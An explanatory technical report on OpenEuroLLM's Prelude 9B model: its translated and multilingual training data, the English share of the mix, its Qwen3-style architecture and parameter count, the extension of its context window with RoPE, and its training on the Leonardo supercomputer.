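These counts use the Gemma 3 tokenizer, so counts with Prelude's tokenizer would differ, especially for Georgian. The MultiSynt/MT figures are similar across languages because the text is translated from the same English documents. The translated collection is larger than HPLT 3.0 in 28 of the 36 languages and has about 180 times as much Maltese.

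Idahl and colleagues then tested how useful the translations were for training. They trained models with 2.15 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of either translated text or HPLT 2.0, the version available when they started. On average across Danish, Dutch, Italian, Portuguese and Swedish, the models trained on OPUS-MT translations matched the final score of the HPLT 2.0 models after about 28 billion tokens, and scored about 15 percent higher after the full 100 billion.

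As the researchers acknowledge, translation may not have caused this gain. The English source had passed a much stricter quality filter than HPLT 2.0, which alone could explain it. A fair test would filter the native text just as strictly. In a small language, though, that might leave almost nothing to train on, so translation could still be the better option.

The tests may also favour a model trained on translated English web pages, because many multilingual benchmarks are themselves translated from English. Idahl and colleagues looked up the 20 training documents closest in meaning to each test question. For ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, 82 percent of these documents came from MultiSynt/MT and the rest from HPLT 2.0. For HellaSwag, in which the model picks the most plausible continuation of a text, 53 percent came from MultiSynt/MT. The researchers do not treat this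 as proof that the match between training data and tests caused the higher scores.

A second phase of the project received 500,000 node hours on MareNostrum 5 for the year starting in December 2025. It aims to produce synthetic text in 40 languages and to judge the quality of existing documents with a new program, according to EuroHPC JU's *MultiSynt*.

### Does translated text make a worse model?

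Translated text can be grammatical and still sound foreign, a problem linguists call translationese. Hartel and Dürr give the example of "Drive safe!", which a system might translate literally as "Fahre sicher!", though a German would more naturally say "Komm gut an!" ("arrive safely"). A model trained on enough such sentences may start to produce them.

The evidence on fluency is mixed. Idahl and colleagues gave models 100 unfinished sentences in each of five languages and had another language model, DeepSeek V3.1, compare the continuations with those of a model trained on HPLT 2.0. The models trained on translations did at least as well. Those trained on Tower+ output beat those trained on OPUS-MT output, although the two had scored almost the same on multiple-choice tests in Swedish. Better translations therefore seem to improve fluency, even if ordinary benchmarks don't show the difference.

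Human readers were less positive about the model trained on translations. In a blind comparison with 482 judgements, they preferred the HPLT 2.0 model more often in every language tested except Norwegian Bokmål: Swedish, Finnish, Dutch, Danish and Spanish. The result is preliminary, because about half the judgements were for Swedish and just 20 were for Spanish. It is still a reason to doubt the automatic judge, since people who speak a language are better able to notice unnatural phrasing.

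Even a perfect translation keeps the subject matter of the original, so a page about buying a house in Miami is still about Miami in German. Hartel and Dürr warn that a model trained mostly on such pages would learn "to speak German about a world that looks American", though they don't object to the pages themselves. Aleph Alpha has invested in its own German data, so it has a reason to stress the weaknesses of translation.

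Norwegian tests support the concern, however. Idahl and colleagues trained four models that differed only in their Norwegian text. Two used native text from HPLT 2.0 or 3.0, and two used translations. The models trained on native text were better throughout training at completing Norwegian idioms and answering quiz questions from the public broadcaster NRK, and they had a higher average score across 33 tasks. Later in training, the models trained on translations did better on Norwegian versions of two English tests, CommonsenseQA and OpenBookQA. Translated text seems to help with general knowledge and reasoning, and native text with knowledge of the language and the country.

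Idahl and colleagues recommend combining native and translated text, as OpenEuroLLM did for Prelude. The risk is probably small in German or French, which have plenty of native text. It is greatest in Irish and Maltese, where translations could easily outnumber native documents by a hundred to one unless the developers limited the share of translations. Nobody has tested the effect in these two languages, since the experiments covered only languages with a medium or large supply of text. The translated pages are also somewhat dated, because their English originals go up to 2024, while OpenEuroLLM gives the end of 2025 as Prelude's knowledge cutoff.

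### 35, 36 or 41 languages

OpenEuroLLM's announcement puts the number of languages in Prelude's training text at 35, while the project page puts it at 36. OpenEuroLLM's July 2026 description of the checkpoints lists 41 language or script codes.

The 41 codes cover the same 36 languages, because four languages have more than one code. Latvian has three, for Latvian, Standard Latvian and Latgalian. Estonian, Albanian and Norwegian have two each.

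The consortium's 2025 list of 36 target languages contains the 24 official EU languages, including English, along with Catalan, Basque and Galician. It also has Icelandic, Norwegian and seven languages from EU candidate countries, among them Ukrainian, Turkish and Georgian. The announcement gives a total of 35 and does not explain the difference. MultiSynt/MT also has 36 languages, but it leaves out English and counts the two written forms of Norwegian, Bokmål and Nynorsk, separately.

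## How much of the training text is English, and why that matters

English, mathematics and program code together make up about 80 percent of Prelude's training text, and all other languages make up the other 20 percent, according to OpenEuroLLM's release announcement. The project page overstates the English share by giving the split as 80 percent English and 20 percent other languages. In three comparable European models, code and mathematics take up between 5 and 15 percent of the text. If Prelude is similar, English alone would be around 65 to 75 percent, or roughly seven trillion tokens.

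### What 20 percent comes to

Twenty percent of ten trillion tokens is two trillion. Split equally among 35 languages, that would be about 57 billion tokens each. An equal split is unlikely, because some languages have hundreds of times as much text as others.

Outside its data repository, OpenEuroLLM gives only the two totals, but the sizes of HPLT 3.0 and the machine-translated MultiSynt/MT allow a rough estimate of the spread:

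| How the two trillion tokens are divided | German | Czech | Maltese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equally among 35 languages | 57 billion | 57 billion | 57 billion |
| In proportion to HPLT 3.0 | 287 billion | 59 billion | 0.5 billion |
| In proportion to HPLT 3.0 and MultiSynt/MT together | 159 billion | 56 billion | 40 billion |

These figures are estimates based on how much text is available, not OpenEuroLLM's own counts. Czech gets nearly the same amount in every case, while the amount of Maltese depends almost entirely on how much translated text the developers used. Giving Maltese an equal share using only native text would mean repeating each document 57 times, and repetition stops helping after about four passes.

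### The mixes of other European models

Four other European models have a much lower share of English. EuroLLM-9B's training text was 50 percent English at first and 32.5 percent later (Martins, Alves and colleagues, 2025, *EuroLLM-9B*). Teuken-7B covers the 24 official EU languages, and its training text was 41.7 percent English (Ali, Fromm and colleagues, 2024, *Teuken-7B-Base & Teuken-7B-Instruct*). Fraunhofer IAIS and Research Center Jülich, both now members of OpenEuroLLM, helped to build it. Luciole-8B, from the software company LINAGORA and its partners, is mainly a French and English model, and OpenLLM-France's *Model Card for Luciole-8B-Base* gives its language mix. TildeOpen, a 30-billion-parameter model from the Latvian company Tilde, has the least English of the four. *TildeOpen LLM* (Bergmanis, Kronis and colleagues, 2026) lists its tokens by language.

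| Model | All training tokens | English | Code and mathematics | Other languages | Tokens in other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prelude 9B | 10 trillion | 80% with code and mathematics | included in the 80% | 20% | 2.0 trillion |
| EuroLLM-9B | 4 trillion | 48% | 5% | 47% | 1.9 trillion |
| Teuken-7B | 6 trillion | 42% | not listed separately | up to 58% | up to 3.5 trillion |
| Luciole-8B | 5 trillion | 42% | 13% | 43% | 2.1 trillion |
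| TildeOpen 30B | 2 trillion | 20% | 14% | 62% | 1.2 trillion |

The EuroLLM figures are averages over the whole training run. The training text for Luciole and TildeOpen also included a few percent parallel text, in which the same sentences appear in two languages.

Prelude has by far the lowest share of non-English text, but it was trained on about as many non-English tokens as EuroLLM-9B and Luciole because its training run was much longer. The comparison is rough because the models use different tokenizers and different mixes of languages. French accounts for about 1.5 trillion of Luciole's 2.1 trillion non-English tokens, and EuroLLM's total includes Chinese, Japanese, Hindi and Arabic. Bergmanis and colleagues calculate that only about 9 percent of EuroLLM's text was in European languages outside the largest few, which would be around 360 billion tokens. Prelude may well have been trained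 on more than that in its smaller languages.

Small languages get very little text even in training mixes with less English. Irish makes up 0.01 percent of Teuken's training text, or about 0.6 billion tokens, and Maltese makes up 0.09 percent, or about 5 billion tokens.

### Arguments for and against so much English

The simplest argument for a high English share is that more English text is available. EuroHPC JU describes English training text as abundant, while most other European languages lack enough good open text. Developers can therefore filter English web pages much more strictly and still have plenty left.

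But the supply of text doesn't explain the exact split between English and the other languages. OpenEuroLLM could have doubled the other languages' share using HPLT 3.0 alone, without repeating pages or adding translations, though some of the extra text would have been of lower quality than the English text it replaced.

A second argument is transfer, a model's ability to use what it learned in one language when working in another. A model that has read about photosynthesis in English may be able to answer a question about it in Slovak. Developers also hope that code and mathematics teach a model to reason in steps, which could help in any language.

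The argument against training on English is that every English token takes the place of one in another language. Facts learned from English text may carry over to other languages, but the model has to learn Latvian word endings from Latvian text. The subject matter of English text is also a concern, as it is with translated web pages, because the model may answer questions about American courts better than questions about Slovenian ones.

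### Varying English from 0 to 100 percent

The most direct test comes from the Swiss university EPFL. In *Revisiting Multilingual Data Mixtures in Language Model Pretraining*, Foroutan, Teiletche and colleagues (2025) trained models with 1.1 and 3 billion parameters on 30 languages. They varied the share of English in two ways to study different questions.

Every model was trained on 100 billion tokens, so more English meant less of everything else. The models' loss, or prediction error, on the other languages stayed about the same until English reached roughly 40 percent of the training text, then rose.

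With a fixed multilingual budget, every model saw the same 90 billion tokens in other languages, and the researchers added English to that. The largest run had 225 billion tokens, 60 percent of them English. Loss on the other languages hardly changed, so a large amount of English did little harm as long as it didn't replace text in other languages.

OpenEuroLLM's decision was closer to the fixed total budget, because it had planned a run of about ten trillion tokens and had more text in other languages than it used. The English text therefore displaced some of that text. On this evidence, a lower English share would probably have improved Prelude's predictions in at least the larger of its other languages. The loss may be small, though, because Prelude was trained on about 22 times as many tokens in other languages as the models with the fixed multilingual budget, and at some point more text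 brings little improvement. These experiments can't locate that point for Prelude, because a model with nine billion parameters can benefit from more text than one with three billion. Prelude's English share is also probably above the 60 percent that the second set of runs covered.

More English did not lower benchmark scores in other languages under either budget. Foroutan and colleagues used ten benchmarks, mostly made up of multiple-choice questions, which can miss differences in fluency, so the change in loss is a reason for caution even where the scores stay the same.

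### Dividing the rest among large and small languages

The same researchers tested whether adding more languages makes a model worse, an effect known as the curse of multilinguality. They kept English at 40 billion of 100 billion tokens and raised the number of other languages from 25 to 400. When each language's share followed the amount of text available, English loss was 2.678 with both 25 and 400 other languages. The number of languages in Prelude, 35, is therefore unlikely to make the model worse on its own.

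The results were slightly worse when the researchers gave small languages a larger share. They used temperature sampling, a common compromise between proportional and equal shares. If *w* is the amount of text in a language, its share is

share = *w*^(1/τ) ÷ sum of *w*^(1/τ) over all languages

At τ = 1, each language's share is proportional to the text available, and the shares become more equal as τ rises. Foroutan and colleagues used τ = 3.3. With HPLT 3.0, that value would give German about seven times as much text as Maltese, instead of about 600 times. In their experiment, English loss rose from 2.675 with 25 languages to 2.707 with 400, and loss in some other languages rose by up to about 0.1. The researchers attribute these increases partly to noisy text in the smallest languages, which the model saw more often.

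Improving a model's ability in small languages therefore makes it worse at larger ones, but the effect is probably weaker for Prelude than in the experiment, because many of the experiment's 400 languages had far less usable text than Irish or Maltese.

### How far English helps other languages

Ali and colleagues, who developed Teuken, found some evidence that training on English text improves a model's performance in other languages. They wanted to try educational text, and the dataset they chose, FineWeb-Edu, exists only in English. After 2.85 trillion tokens, they continued training one copy of the model on FineWeb-Edu and another on the original multilingual mix. At three trillion tokens, the copy trained on FineWeb-Edu scored about 3 percent better on average across 21 European languages.

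This supports the case for good English text, but the new text differed from the old in quality as well as language. Educational text in 21 languages might have helped even more. The tests were also translated from English, which favours knowledge learned from English pages.

A related language can sometimes help more than English. Foroutan and colleagues trained models on a group of mostly Slavic languages together with English, Russian or both. English and Russian worked about equally well when either made up no more than half of the text, but Russian was slightly better from 60 percent upwards. Using both gave the lowest loss at every stage the researchers highlight. Russian isn't one of Prelude's target languages, but Polish and Czech text may help with Slovak or Macedonian in the same way.

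Transfer also works from other languages to English. In another experiment, models trained on no English predicted English better when more of their training text was in large languages such as German and French.

### Changing the mix during training

A developer can change the mix during training. EuroLLM-9B's training had three phases, of about 3.6 trillion, 400 billion and 40 billion tokens, each with a different mix.

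To choose the second mix, Martins and colleagues tried three versions on their smaller model, EuroLLM-1.7B, with 80 billion tokens each:

| English | Code and mathematics | Everything else |
|---|---|---|
| 48% | 7% | 45% |
| 40% | 15% | 45% |
| 32.5% | 7% | 60.5% |

The version with the least English did best on HellaSwag and was clearly ahead on MMLU, a broad exam, but it was slightly behind on the science questions of ARC-Challenge. The first and third versions have the same amount of code and mathematics, so comparing them shows the effect of moving 15.5 percentage points from English to other languages. These results are evidence against a very high English share, at least late in training. But the scores are averages over 11 languages, the smallest of which is Danish, so they don't measure performance in Maltese or Latvian.

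For the short third phase, the team tested mixes on the full 9B model and raised code and mathematics to 23 percent. Scores on ARC-Challenge and MMLU then rose faster than before, while HellaSwag fell slightly. That fits the idea that code and mathematics improve reasoning, but the team also added synthetic multiple-choice questions in this phase, and practice with the format could account for part of the gain. The 9B model's successor, *EuroLLM-22B*, also has three training phases, with the best multilingual web pages used in the later ones.

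Bergmanis and colleagues went further with TildeOpen, training it on equal language shares for the first 150 billion tokens, on shares closer to the natural ones for the next 1.35 trillion, and on equal shares again for the last 500 billion. They also repeated text in small languages up to 2.5 times, but the smallest languages still could not reach equal shares. The whole run used 397 billion tokens of English, 23 billion of Latvian, 1.1 billion of Maltese and 0.03 billion of Latgalian, a regional language of Latvia.

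The team compared TildeOpen with EuroLLM-22B in a preview version, the Spanish model ALIA-40B and Google's Gemma 2 27B:

| Test | TildeOpen | EuroLLM-22B | ALIA-40B | Gemma 2 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telling correct from incorrect grammar (MultiBLiMP) | 99.0% | 96.4% | 96.7% | 95.7% |
| Questions about a given text (Belebele) | 84.7% | 82.5% | 76.8% | 79.5% |
| Translated exam questions (MMLU) | 59.9% | 59.3% | 60.7% | 69.3% |
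| National school exams in the original languages | 66.6% | 62.5% | 62.7% | 71.2% |

Professional editors also marked errors in texts that three of the models wrote in Latvian and Estonian. In Latvian, TildeOpen made fewer than one error per 100 words, EuroLLM made three, and Gemma 2 made almost ten. In Estonian, TildeOpen made a little over half as many errors as EuroLLM. The test was small, with two editors per language and a few thousand words from each model.

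Gemma 2 had the best exam results but wrote the worst Latvian, so good scores on translated exams would be weak evidence that Prelude writes well in a small language. The school exams also give some support to the worry about English-centred knowledge, because TildeOpen was level with the other two European models on translated American questions but about four points ahead on European ones.

None of this proves that alternating the shares caused TildeOpen's results. The models also differ in size, tokenizer and data, and Tilde did not train a comparison model with a constant mix. Foroutan and colleagues found no lasting benefit for non-English languages when they introduced languages in stages. But all their runs ended on the full multilingual mix, so they did not test changing the balance at the end, as Tilde and EuroLLM did.

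During annealing, the last fifth of Prelude's training run, the training program made smaller and smaller changes to the parameters. OpenEuroLLM is still preparing the text used in this phase for publication. Until it is published, outsiders can't check whether the consortium gave languages other than English a larger share of it.

### OpenEuroLLM's own experiments

The consortium studied this question with its two-billion-parameter models, each trained on four trillion tokens. These runs are much longer than those of Foroutan and colleagues and use the consortium's own choice of languages, so they should be the best available guide to Prelude's mix.

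OpenEuroLLM said in March 2026 that the results would inform its decisions about larger models, but the release announcement gives no reason for the 80/20 split and doesn't mention the experiments. The consortium was still planning its first large model in March, so it could have used the results. Its two experimental 9B models with different data mixes may also have helped. The split may therefore rest on good evidence, but OpenEuroLLM has not said whether a 70/30 mix did worse, or whether it accepted weaker results in small languages for better ones in English.

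## The network's design and its long context

Prelude is a transformer, the kind of neural network behind almost all current language models. Its layout closely follows Qwen3, a model family from the Chinese company Alibaba Cloud, but OpenEuroLLM trained the parameters itself. For most of its training, it processed sequences of 4,096 tokens. OpenEuroLLM later extended the limit to 262,144 tokens, 64 times as many.

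### From a token to a prediction

Suppose the prompt is "The capital of France is" and each word is one token. The network predicts the next token by processing the last one, "is", in three stages.

The model first looks up the token's number in the input table, which has a row of 4,096 numbers for every vocabulary entry. This row, called an embedding, is the same wherever the token occurs. The row then passes through 36 layers, which gradually add information about the context. Each layer has an attention step, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward step, which processes each token separately. Both steps add their results to the 4,096 numbers instead of replacing them.

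All this adding tends to make the numbers grow. Before each step, the network therefore rescales its input with RMSNorm (root mean square normalization):

RMSNorm(*x*)ⱼ = *g*ⱼ × *x*ⱼ ÷ √(mean of *x*² + 0.00001)

Here *x*ⱼ is one of the 4,096 numbers and *g*ⱼ is its trained parameter. The small constant prevents division by zero. For an input of just 3 and 4, the mean of the squares is 12.5 and its square root is 3.54, so the results are 0.85 and 1.13 before multiplying by *g*.

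In the attention step, the network multiplies the rescaled numbers by three matrices to produce a query, a key and a value for each token. The query works like a search term, the key like a label, and the value like the content behind the label. The network compares the query of "is" with the keys of all five tokens in the prompt and gives each token a score. It can't use later tokens, because it has to predict them.

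Prelude makes these comparisons in 32 parallel units called attention heads, each with its own query of 128 numbers. One head might give "France" the highest score and another "capital". The heads share eight sets of keys and values, with four heads to each set. This arrangement, called grouped-query attention, is mainly meant to save memory when the text is long.

Two things happen to the queries and keys before the comparison. QK-norm applies RMSNorm to each of them, and rotary position encoding (RoPE) then adds information about where each token is in the text. For a query *q* and a key *k*, the score and the resulting weight are

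score = *q* · *k* ÷ √128

weight = e^score ÷ sum of e^score over all available tokens

Leaving aside the trained factors *g*, QK-norm gives each query and key a length of about √128, so the score stays between about −11.3 and 11.3. Without such a limit, scores can become so large that one token gets nearly all the weight, which can make training unstable.

Each head uses the weights to average the values. The network joins the 32 results, multiplies them by a fourth matrix and adds the product to the token's 4,096 numbers.

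The feed-forward step uses a design called SwiGLU:

output = *W*_down × [SiLU(*W*_gate × *x*) ⊙ (*W*_up × *x*)], where SiLU(*z*) = *z* ÷ (1 + e^(−*z*))

The matrices *W*_gate and *W*_up each turn the 4,096 numbers into 12,288. The symbol ⊙ means the network multiplies the two lists number by number, so the first list scales the second. SiLU turns 5 into 4.97 but −5 into −0.03, so a strongly negative number in the first list brings the matching number in the second almost to zero. *W*_down then turns the result back into 4,096 numbers.

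After the last layer, the network applies RMSNorm once more and scores each vocabulary entry by comparing the result with that entry's row in a second vocabulary table. The same formula that produced the attention weights then turns the scores into probabilities.

### Where the nine billion parameters are

The dimensions that OpenEuroLLM published in July 2026 are enough to reproduce Prelude's parameter count exactly.

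| Part | Calculation | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Query matrix | 4,096 × 4,096 | 16,777,216 |
| Key matrix | 4,096 × 1,024 | 4,194,304 |
| Value matrix | 4,096 × 1,024 | 4,194,304 |
| Attention output matrix | 4,096 × 4,096 | 16,777,216 |
| QK-norm | 2 × 128 | 256 |
| SwiGLU matrices | 3 × 4,096 × 12,288 | 150,994,944 |
| RMSNorm before each step | 2 × 4,096 | 8,192 |
| **One layer** | sum of the above | **192,946,432** |
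| 36 layers | 36 × 192,946,432 | 6,946,071,552 |
| Final RMSNorm | 4,096 | 4,096 |
| **Body of the network** | layers and final RMSNorm | **6,946,075,648** |
| Input vocabulary table | 262,272 × 4,096 | 1,074,266,112 |
| Output vocabulary table | 262,272 × 4,096 | 1,074,266,112 |
| **Total** | body and both tables | **9,094,607,872** |

The key and value matrices are a quarter as wide as the query matrix because the 32 heads share eight sets of keys and values. If every head had its own set, the network would need about 900 million more parameters.

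The number of separate parameter blocks in the model files provides another check on the design. Each layer has 11: four attention matrices, three SwiGLU matrices and four sets of normalization factors. The 36 layers, two vocabulary tables and final RMSNorm add up to 399 blocks, which matches the number OpenEuroLLM lists.

Feed-forward matrices make up about 60 percent of Prelude's parameters, attention 17 percent and the two vocabulary tables almost 24 percent. OpenEuroLLM kept the input and output tables separate, or "untied". Using one table for both, as some models do, would have saved more than a billion parameters. Rounding up the vocabulary size makes the tables easier to divide among processors but leaves 127 unused rows in each.

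Doubling the vocabulary from 131,072 to 262,144 entries used as many parameters as five or six extra layers would have. Prelude has 36 layers, while EuroLLM-9B, which has a smaller vocabulary but the same layer width and almost the same total size, has 42. More layers usually help a model, though probably not by much at this scale, and no experiment with Prelude has isolated the effect.

### What comes from Qwen3

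Prelude shares all the main design choices described above with Qwen3. NVIDIA's *Qwen3* page lists dense models with 0.6, 1.7, 4, 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters, so there is no Qwen3 9B that OpenEuroLLM could have renamed. The closest match is Qwen3 8B, which, like Prelude, has 36 layers with a width of 4,096 and about 6.95 billion parameters outside its vocabulary tables. Nearly all of the difference in size comes from Qwen3's smaller vocabulary of about 152,000 entries.

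A network's layout determines which calculations it does, and its weights determine the results. Prelude's weights come from OpenEuroLLM's own training run, as GeekRadar points out, so the model did not inherit any of Qwen3's learned knowledge through them. Training Qwen3's weights further would have produced a modified Qwen3. Alibaba has not published the full training data for Qwen3, so researchers could not trace that data's influence in a model built on those weights.

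Prelude copies the layout of Qwen3, which common programs for running language models already support. This is probably why Prelude works with them without special code. Using a proven layout also removes one source of uncertainty from an expensive training run. The disadvantage is that Prelude does little to show whether a different design would suit European languages better.

### How RoPE encodes position

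Without position information, attention scores would not depend on word order. The key for "dog" would be the same in "dog bites man" and "man bites dog", at least in the first layer. RoPE fixes this by rotating each query and key by an angle that depends on its position in the text.

It treats the 128 numbers of a query or key as 64 pairs, each of which can be drawn as an arrow on a flat surface. For a token at position *m*, the angle for pair *i* in radians is

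angle = *m* × *b*^(−2*i* ÷ 128), with *i* from 0 to 63

The number *b* is the base, sometimes called theta, which OpenEuroLLM set to 100,000 for the main training run. Pair 0 turns by one radian, about 57 degrees, per token and completes a full turn in just over six tokens, while pair 63 would need about 525,000.

When the network compares a query at position *m* with a key at position *n*, the two rotations partly cancel, so position affects the score only through the difference *m* − *n*. A head trained to attend to the token three places back can therefore do so anywhere in the text. Pairs that rotate quickly distinguish neighbouring tokens, while slower pairs can distinguish distances of hundreds or thousands of tokens.

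Problems arise when the text is longer than the training sequences. According to the documentation of Forgather, a software project for training models, the slow pairs then reach angles for which training never adjusted the query and key matrices. In Prelude, 37 of the 64 pairs complete at least one full turn within 4,096 tokens, so training covered all their angles, but the other 27 pairs do not. Pair 63, for example, turns by less than three degrees over a whole training sequence but would turn by about 180 degrees over 262,144 tokens.

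Raising the base slows down every pair except the first. The table shows how many full turns five of the pairs make with the original base and with a base of 64 million.

| Pair *i* | 4,096 tokens, base 100,000 | 262,144 tokens, base 100,000 | 262,144 tokens, base 64 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 652 | 41,722 | 41,722 |
| 16 | 36.7 | 2,346 | 466 |
| 32 | 2.06 | 132 | 5.2 |
| 48 | 0.12 | 7.4 | 0.06 |
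| 63 | 0.008 | 0.50 | 0.0009 |

With the original base, pair 48 would go from about an eighth of a turn in training to more than seven turns. The higher base keeps 22 of the 27 slow pairs, including pair 48, within the range they covered in training. Keeping all 27 within that range would require a base of about 133 million.

With a higher base, pair 32, for example, turns about 25 times more slowly than before, so it becomes less useful for telling nearby positions apart. Because the network was trained with the old speeds, developers normally train it further on long texts so that it can adjust to the new ones.

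### From 4,096 tokens to 262,144

OpenEuroLLM's release announcement gives the old and new context lengths as "4K" and "256k". In computing, "k" often stands for 1,024, so 256k is 262,144 tokens, although Cornelißen and GeekRadar round it to 256,000. The tokenizer's vocabulary happens to have the same nominal size, so "256k" in a file name can refer to either.

The new RoPE base is probably 64 million, but this needs confirmation for the finished model. birgermoell gives that figure for a chat model made in July 2026 from an extended Prelude checkpoint. The checkpoint comes from OpenEuroLLM's own account and has "theta64m" in its name. birgermoell's *oellm-9b-256k-simpo* describes a second chat model from the same checkpoint, with the same base and a limit of exactly 262,144 tokens. But the checkpoint is months older than the December release, and OpenEuroLLM could have changed the setting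 since. A model's configuration file normally includes the base, so checking it should take only a minute.

OpenEuroLLM's announcement does not describe the text used for the extension or give its size. The choice of text matters because ordinary web pages are too short to teach a model to use distant information. Joining hundreds of them would fill a long sequence, but a model could predict nearly all of it from the current page alone. PDF reports and program code would be obvious choices, and both are in Prelude's main training data, but there is no evidence that the consortium used them for the extension.

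Mistral 7B, a French model of similar size, gives an idea of what such an extension can involve. *Scaling Context, Not Parameters* (2025) describes how researchers extended it, with a first phase of 1.2 billion tokens from long documents. The text was 70 percent program code, 15 percent web pages, 10 percent research papers and 5 percent public-domain books. They trained on 640 million tokens in sequences of 300,000 tokens and on 560 million in sequences of 600,000.

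That is only about 2,100 sequences of the shorter length and 900 of the longer one. A similar amount of text would be about 0.01 percent of the text used in Prelude's whole training run, so a long context can require little extra data. But the Mistral model became much worse at finding information once texts exceeded 300,000 tokens, even though half of its extension training had used sequences twice that long. The researchers named the checkpoint after the 300,000 tokens it could use well. To fix this, they then raised its RoPE base from 25 million to 75 million.

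### The memory a long text needs

A model that generates text one token at a time would waste a lot of work if it recalculated everything at each step. The keys and values of earlier tokens never change, because tokens can't draw on anything that comes after them. The program running the model therefore stores them in what is called the KV cache. For Prelude, each token in the cache takes up

2 (key and value) × 36 layers × 8 sets × 128 numbers × 2 bytes = 147,456 bytes

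The cache grows in direct proportion to the length of the text, while the weights always take up 18.2 GB.

| Tokens | KV cache | Cache and weights | Cache without grouped-query attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 0.6 GB | 18.8 GB | 2.4 GB |
| 32,768 | 4.8 GB | 23.0 GB | 19.3 GB |
| 131,072 | 19.3 GB | 37.5 GB | 77.3 GB |
| 262,144 | 38.7 GB | 56.8 GB | 154.6 GB |

At about 123,000 tokens, the cache becomes larger than the model. A graphics card with 24 GB of memory could hold the weights and a cache of roughly 32,000 tokens, but with very little room for the calculations. A data-centre card with 80 GB could hold the full context for one user. Several users can share the weights, but each needs a separate cache, so two texts of the maximum length would not fit.

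Grouped-query attention makes the cache four times smaller, so the longest texts need one such card rather than at least three. Developers can shrink the cache further by storing each number in one byte instead of two, usually with a small loss of accuracy.

The amount of cache memory a word takes up depends on the language. With version 1 of the tokenizer, an average English word takes up about 0.18 MB and an average Georgian word about 3.4 MB.

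Computing time also grows, because the model compares each new token with every earlier one in every head and layer. At around 27,000 tokens, these comparisons and the averaging of the values take as much computing per token as all the network's matrices together. At the full length, they take almost ten times as much. In birgermoell's tests, one prompt of about 262,000 tokens took 269 seconds on average, with the model and cache split across eight processors of the LUMI supercomputer. A program designed for serving users would probably be faster.

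### Finding information in a long text

Prelude accepts up to 262,144 tokens of text, but this limit doesn't measure how accurately the model uses that text. OpenEuroLLM's announcement reports no long-context scores, so the best available evidence comes from birgermoell's chat model.

The password test on that model is a needle-in-a-haystack test. Each prompt was repetitive filler about an archive, with one sentence that gave the password for a numbered record and a question about the password at the end. birgermoell tried eight prompt lengths, from 512 to about 262,000 tokens, and put the password sentence at the start, one quarter of the way through, halfway, three quarters of the way through and at the end.

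The model's perfect score with passwords made of ordinary words is good evidence that the extension worked in a basic sense, since the model could retrieve information from any of the five places, even at the maximum length. The result is more impressive because birgermoell trained the chat model only on sequences of up to 4,096 tokens, so the ability must have come from the extended checkpoint and remained after the later training.

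However, the model had only five attempts at each length, and one that succeeded just 55 percent of the time would still get all five right about one time in 20. The test was also easy, because the password looked nothing like the repetitive text around it. In a real contract or case file, the relevant sentence often resembles dozens of others.

The chat model also became worse at following instructions in long texts. The prompt ended with an instruction to answer with only the password. The model did so in 23 of the 25 cases up to about 8,000 tokens, but in only two of the five at 32,000 and in none at 128,000 or 262,000. When it failed, it usually gave the correct password in a full sentence. Since the instruction came right before the answer, the length of the text itself seems to have interfered, possibly because the chat training had included no texts that long.

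In some of the shorter prompts where the model failed to repeat a random code, it gave the record number instead. In one prompt of about 8,000 tokens, it answered "N/A" although the code was right before the question, so distance can't explain that mistake. birgermoell attributes the errors to confusion between similar strings of characters, and warns that the better results in longer texts don't show that length improves the model.

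The same tests can show only large side effects of the higher RoPE base. The chat model found every word password in short texts, so the change did not ruin its use of nearby information. To measure a small loss in ordinary writing or prediction, researchers would need a second copy of the model that differs only in its RoPE base.

None of these results applies directly to the finished Prelude, which had more training after the checkpoint that birgermoell used and has had no chat training. They may not apply to birgermoell's second chat model either, because it had another round of training on texts of no more than 1,024 tokens and birgermoell has not repeated the password test with it.

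Finding one sentence is also much simpler than most tasks that involve a long text. Summarizing a 300-page report or checking whether two contracts contradict each other requires a model to combine information from many places. Neither chat model has results for such tasks. AI Sweden, a member of the consortium, has said its post-training work includes improving how the models handle long contexts, so the coming instruction-tuned version may do better than these early experiments.

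## How the model was trained on the Leonardo supercomputer

OpenEuroLLM trained Prelude in 1,192,093 steps on 1,024 GPUs of the Leonardo supercomputer in Bologna. In each step, the training program updated all the model's parameters once, using one batch of text.

### One training step

Each step uses a batch of 2,048 sequences of 4,096 tokens, or 8,388,608 tokens in total. The number of steps is ten trillion tokens divided by this batch size, rounded up.

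Because attention never uses later tokens, a single pass through the network predicts the next token at every position in a sequence. The program then averages the loss over the batch. The loss for each token is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the network gave to the correct token. If the network gave three correct tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.9, their losses would be 0.69, 2.30 and 0.11, and the average would be 1.03.

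Next, the program calculates each parameter's gradient, which is the rate at which the loss would change if that parameter were slightly larger. A gradient of 0.002 means that raising the parameter by 0.001 would raise the loss by about 0.000002, so the parameter should go down. The program calculates the gradients from the last layer back to the first, reusing intermediate results from the prediction pass. This backward pass takes about twice as much computing as the prediction pass, however many parameters the model has.

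An unusual batch can produce very large gradients. OpenEuroLLM therefore capped their overall size, the square root of the sum of their squares, at 1. If the size is 5, the program divides every gradient by 5.

Finally, an algorithm called Adam uses the gradients to update the parameters. For each parameter *w* with gradient *g*, it keeps two running averages, here with Prelude's settings:

*m* ← 0.9 × *m* + 0.1 × *g*

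*v* ← 0.95 × *v* + 0.05 × *g*²

*w* ← *w* − η × [*m* ÷ (√*v* + 10⁻⁸) + 0.1 × *w*]

The symbol η is the learning rate. Both averages start at zero, and Adam corrects for this during the first steps. The average *m* mostly reflects roughly the last 10 gradients, and *v* roughly the last 20 squared gradients.

Dividing by √*v* makes the size of the change depend mainly on how consistent the gradients are. If a parameter's gradient is 0.001 at every step, *m* and √*v* are both 0.001, so the parameter moves by the full learning rate. A steady gradient of 0.00001 would move it just as far. If the gradient keeps switching between 0.001 and −0.001, *m* stays close to zero, and the parameter moves about one nineteenth as far.

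The term 0.1 × *w* is weight decay. It pulls parameters towards zero, which mainly stops them from growing without limit during a long run. At Prelude's highest learning rate, a parameter with no gradient would halve in about 20,000 steps. The formula shows weight decay in the form normally used by Megatron, the Nvidia software on which OpenEuroLLM built its training code.

### Sharing the step among 1,024 GPUs

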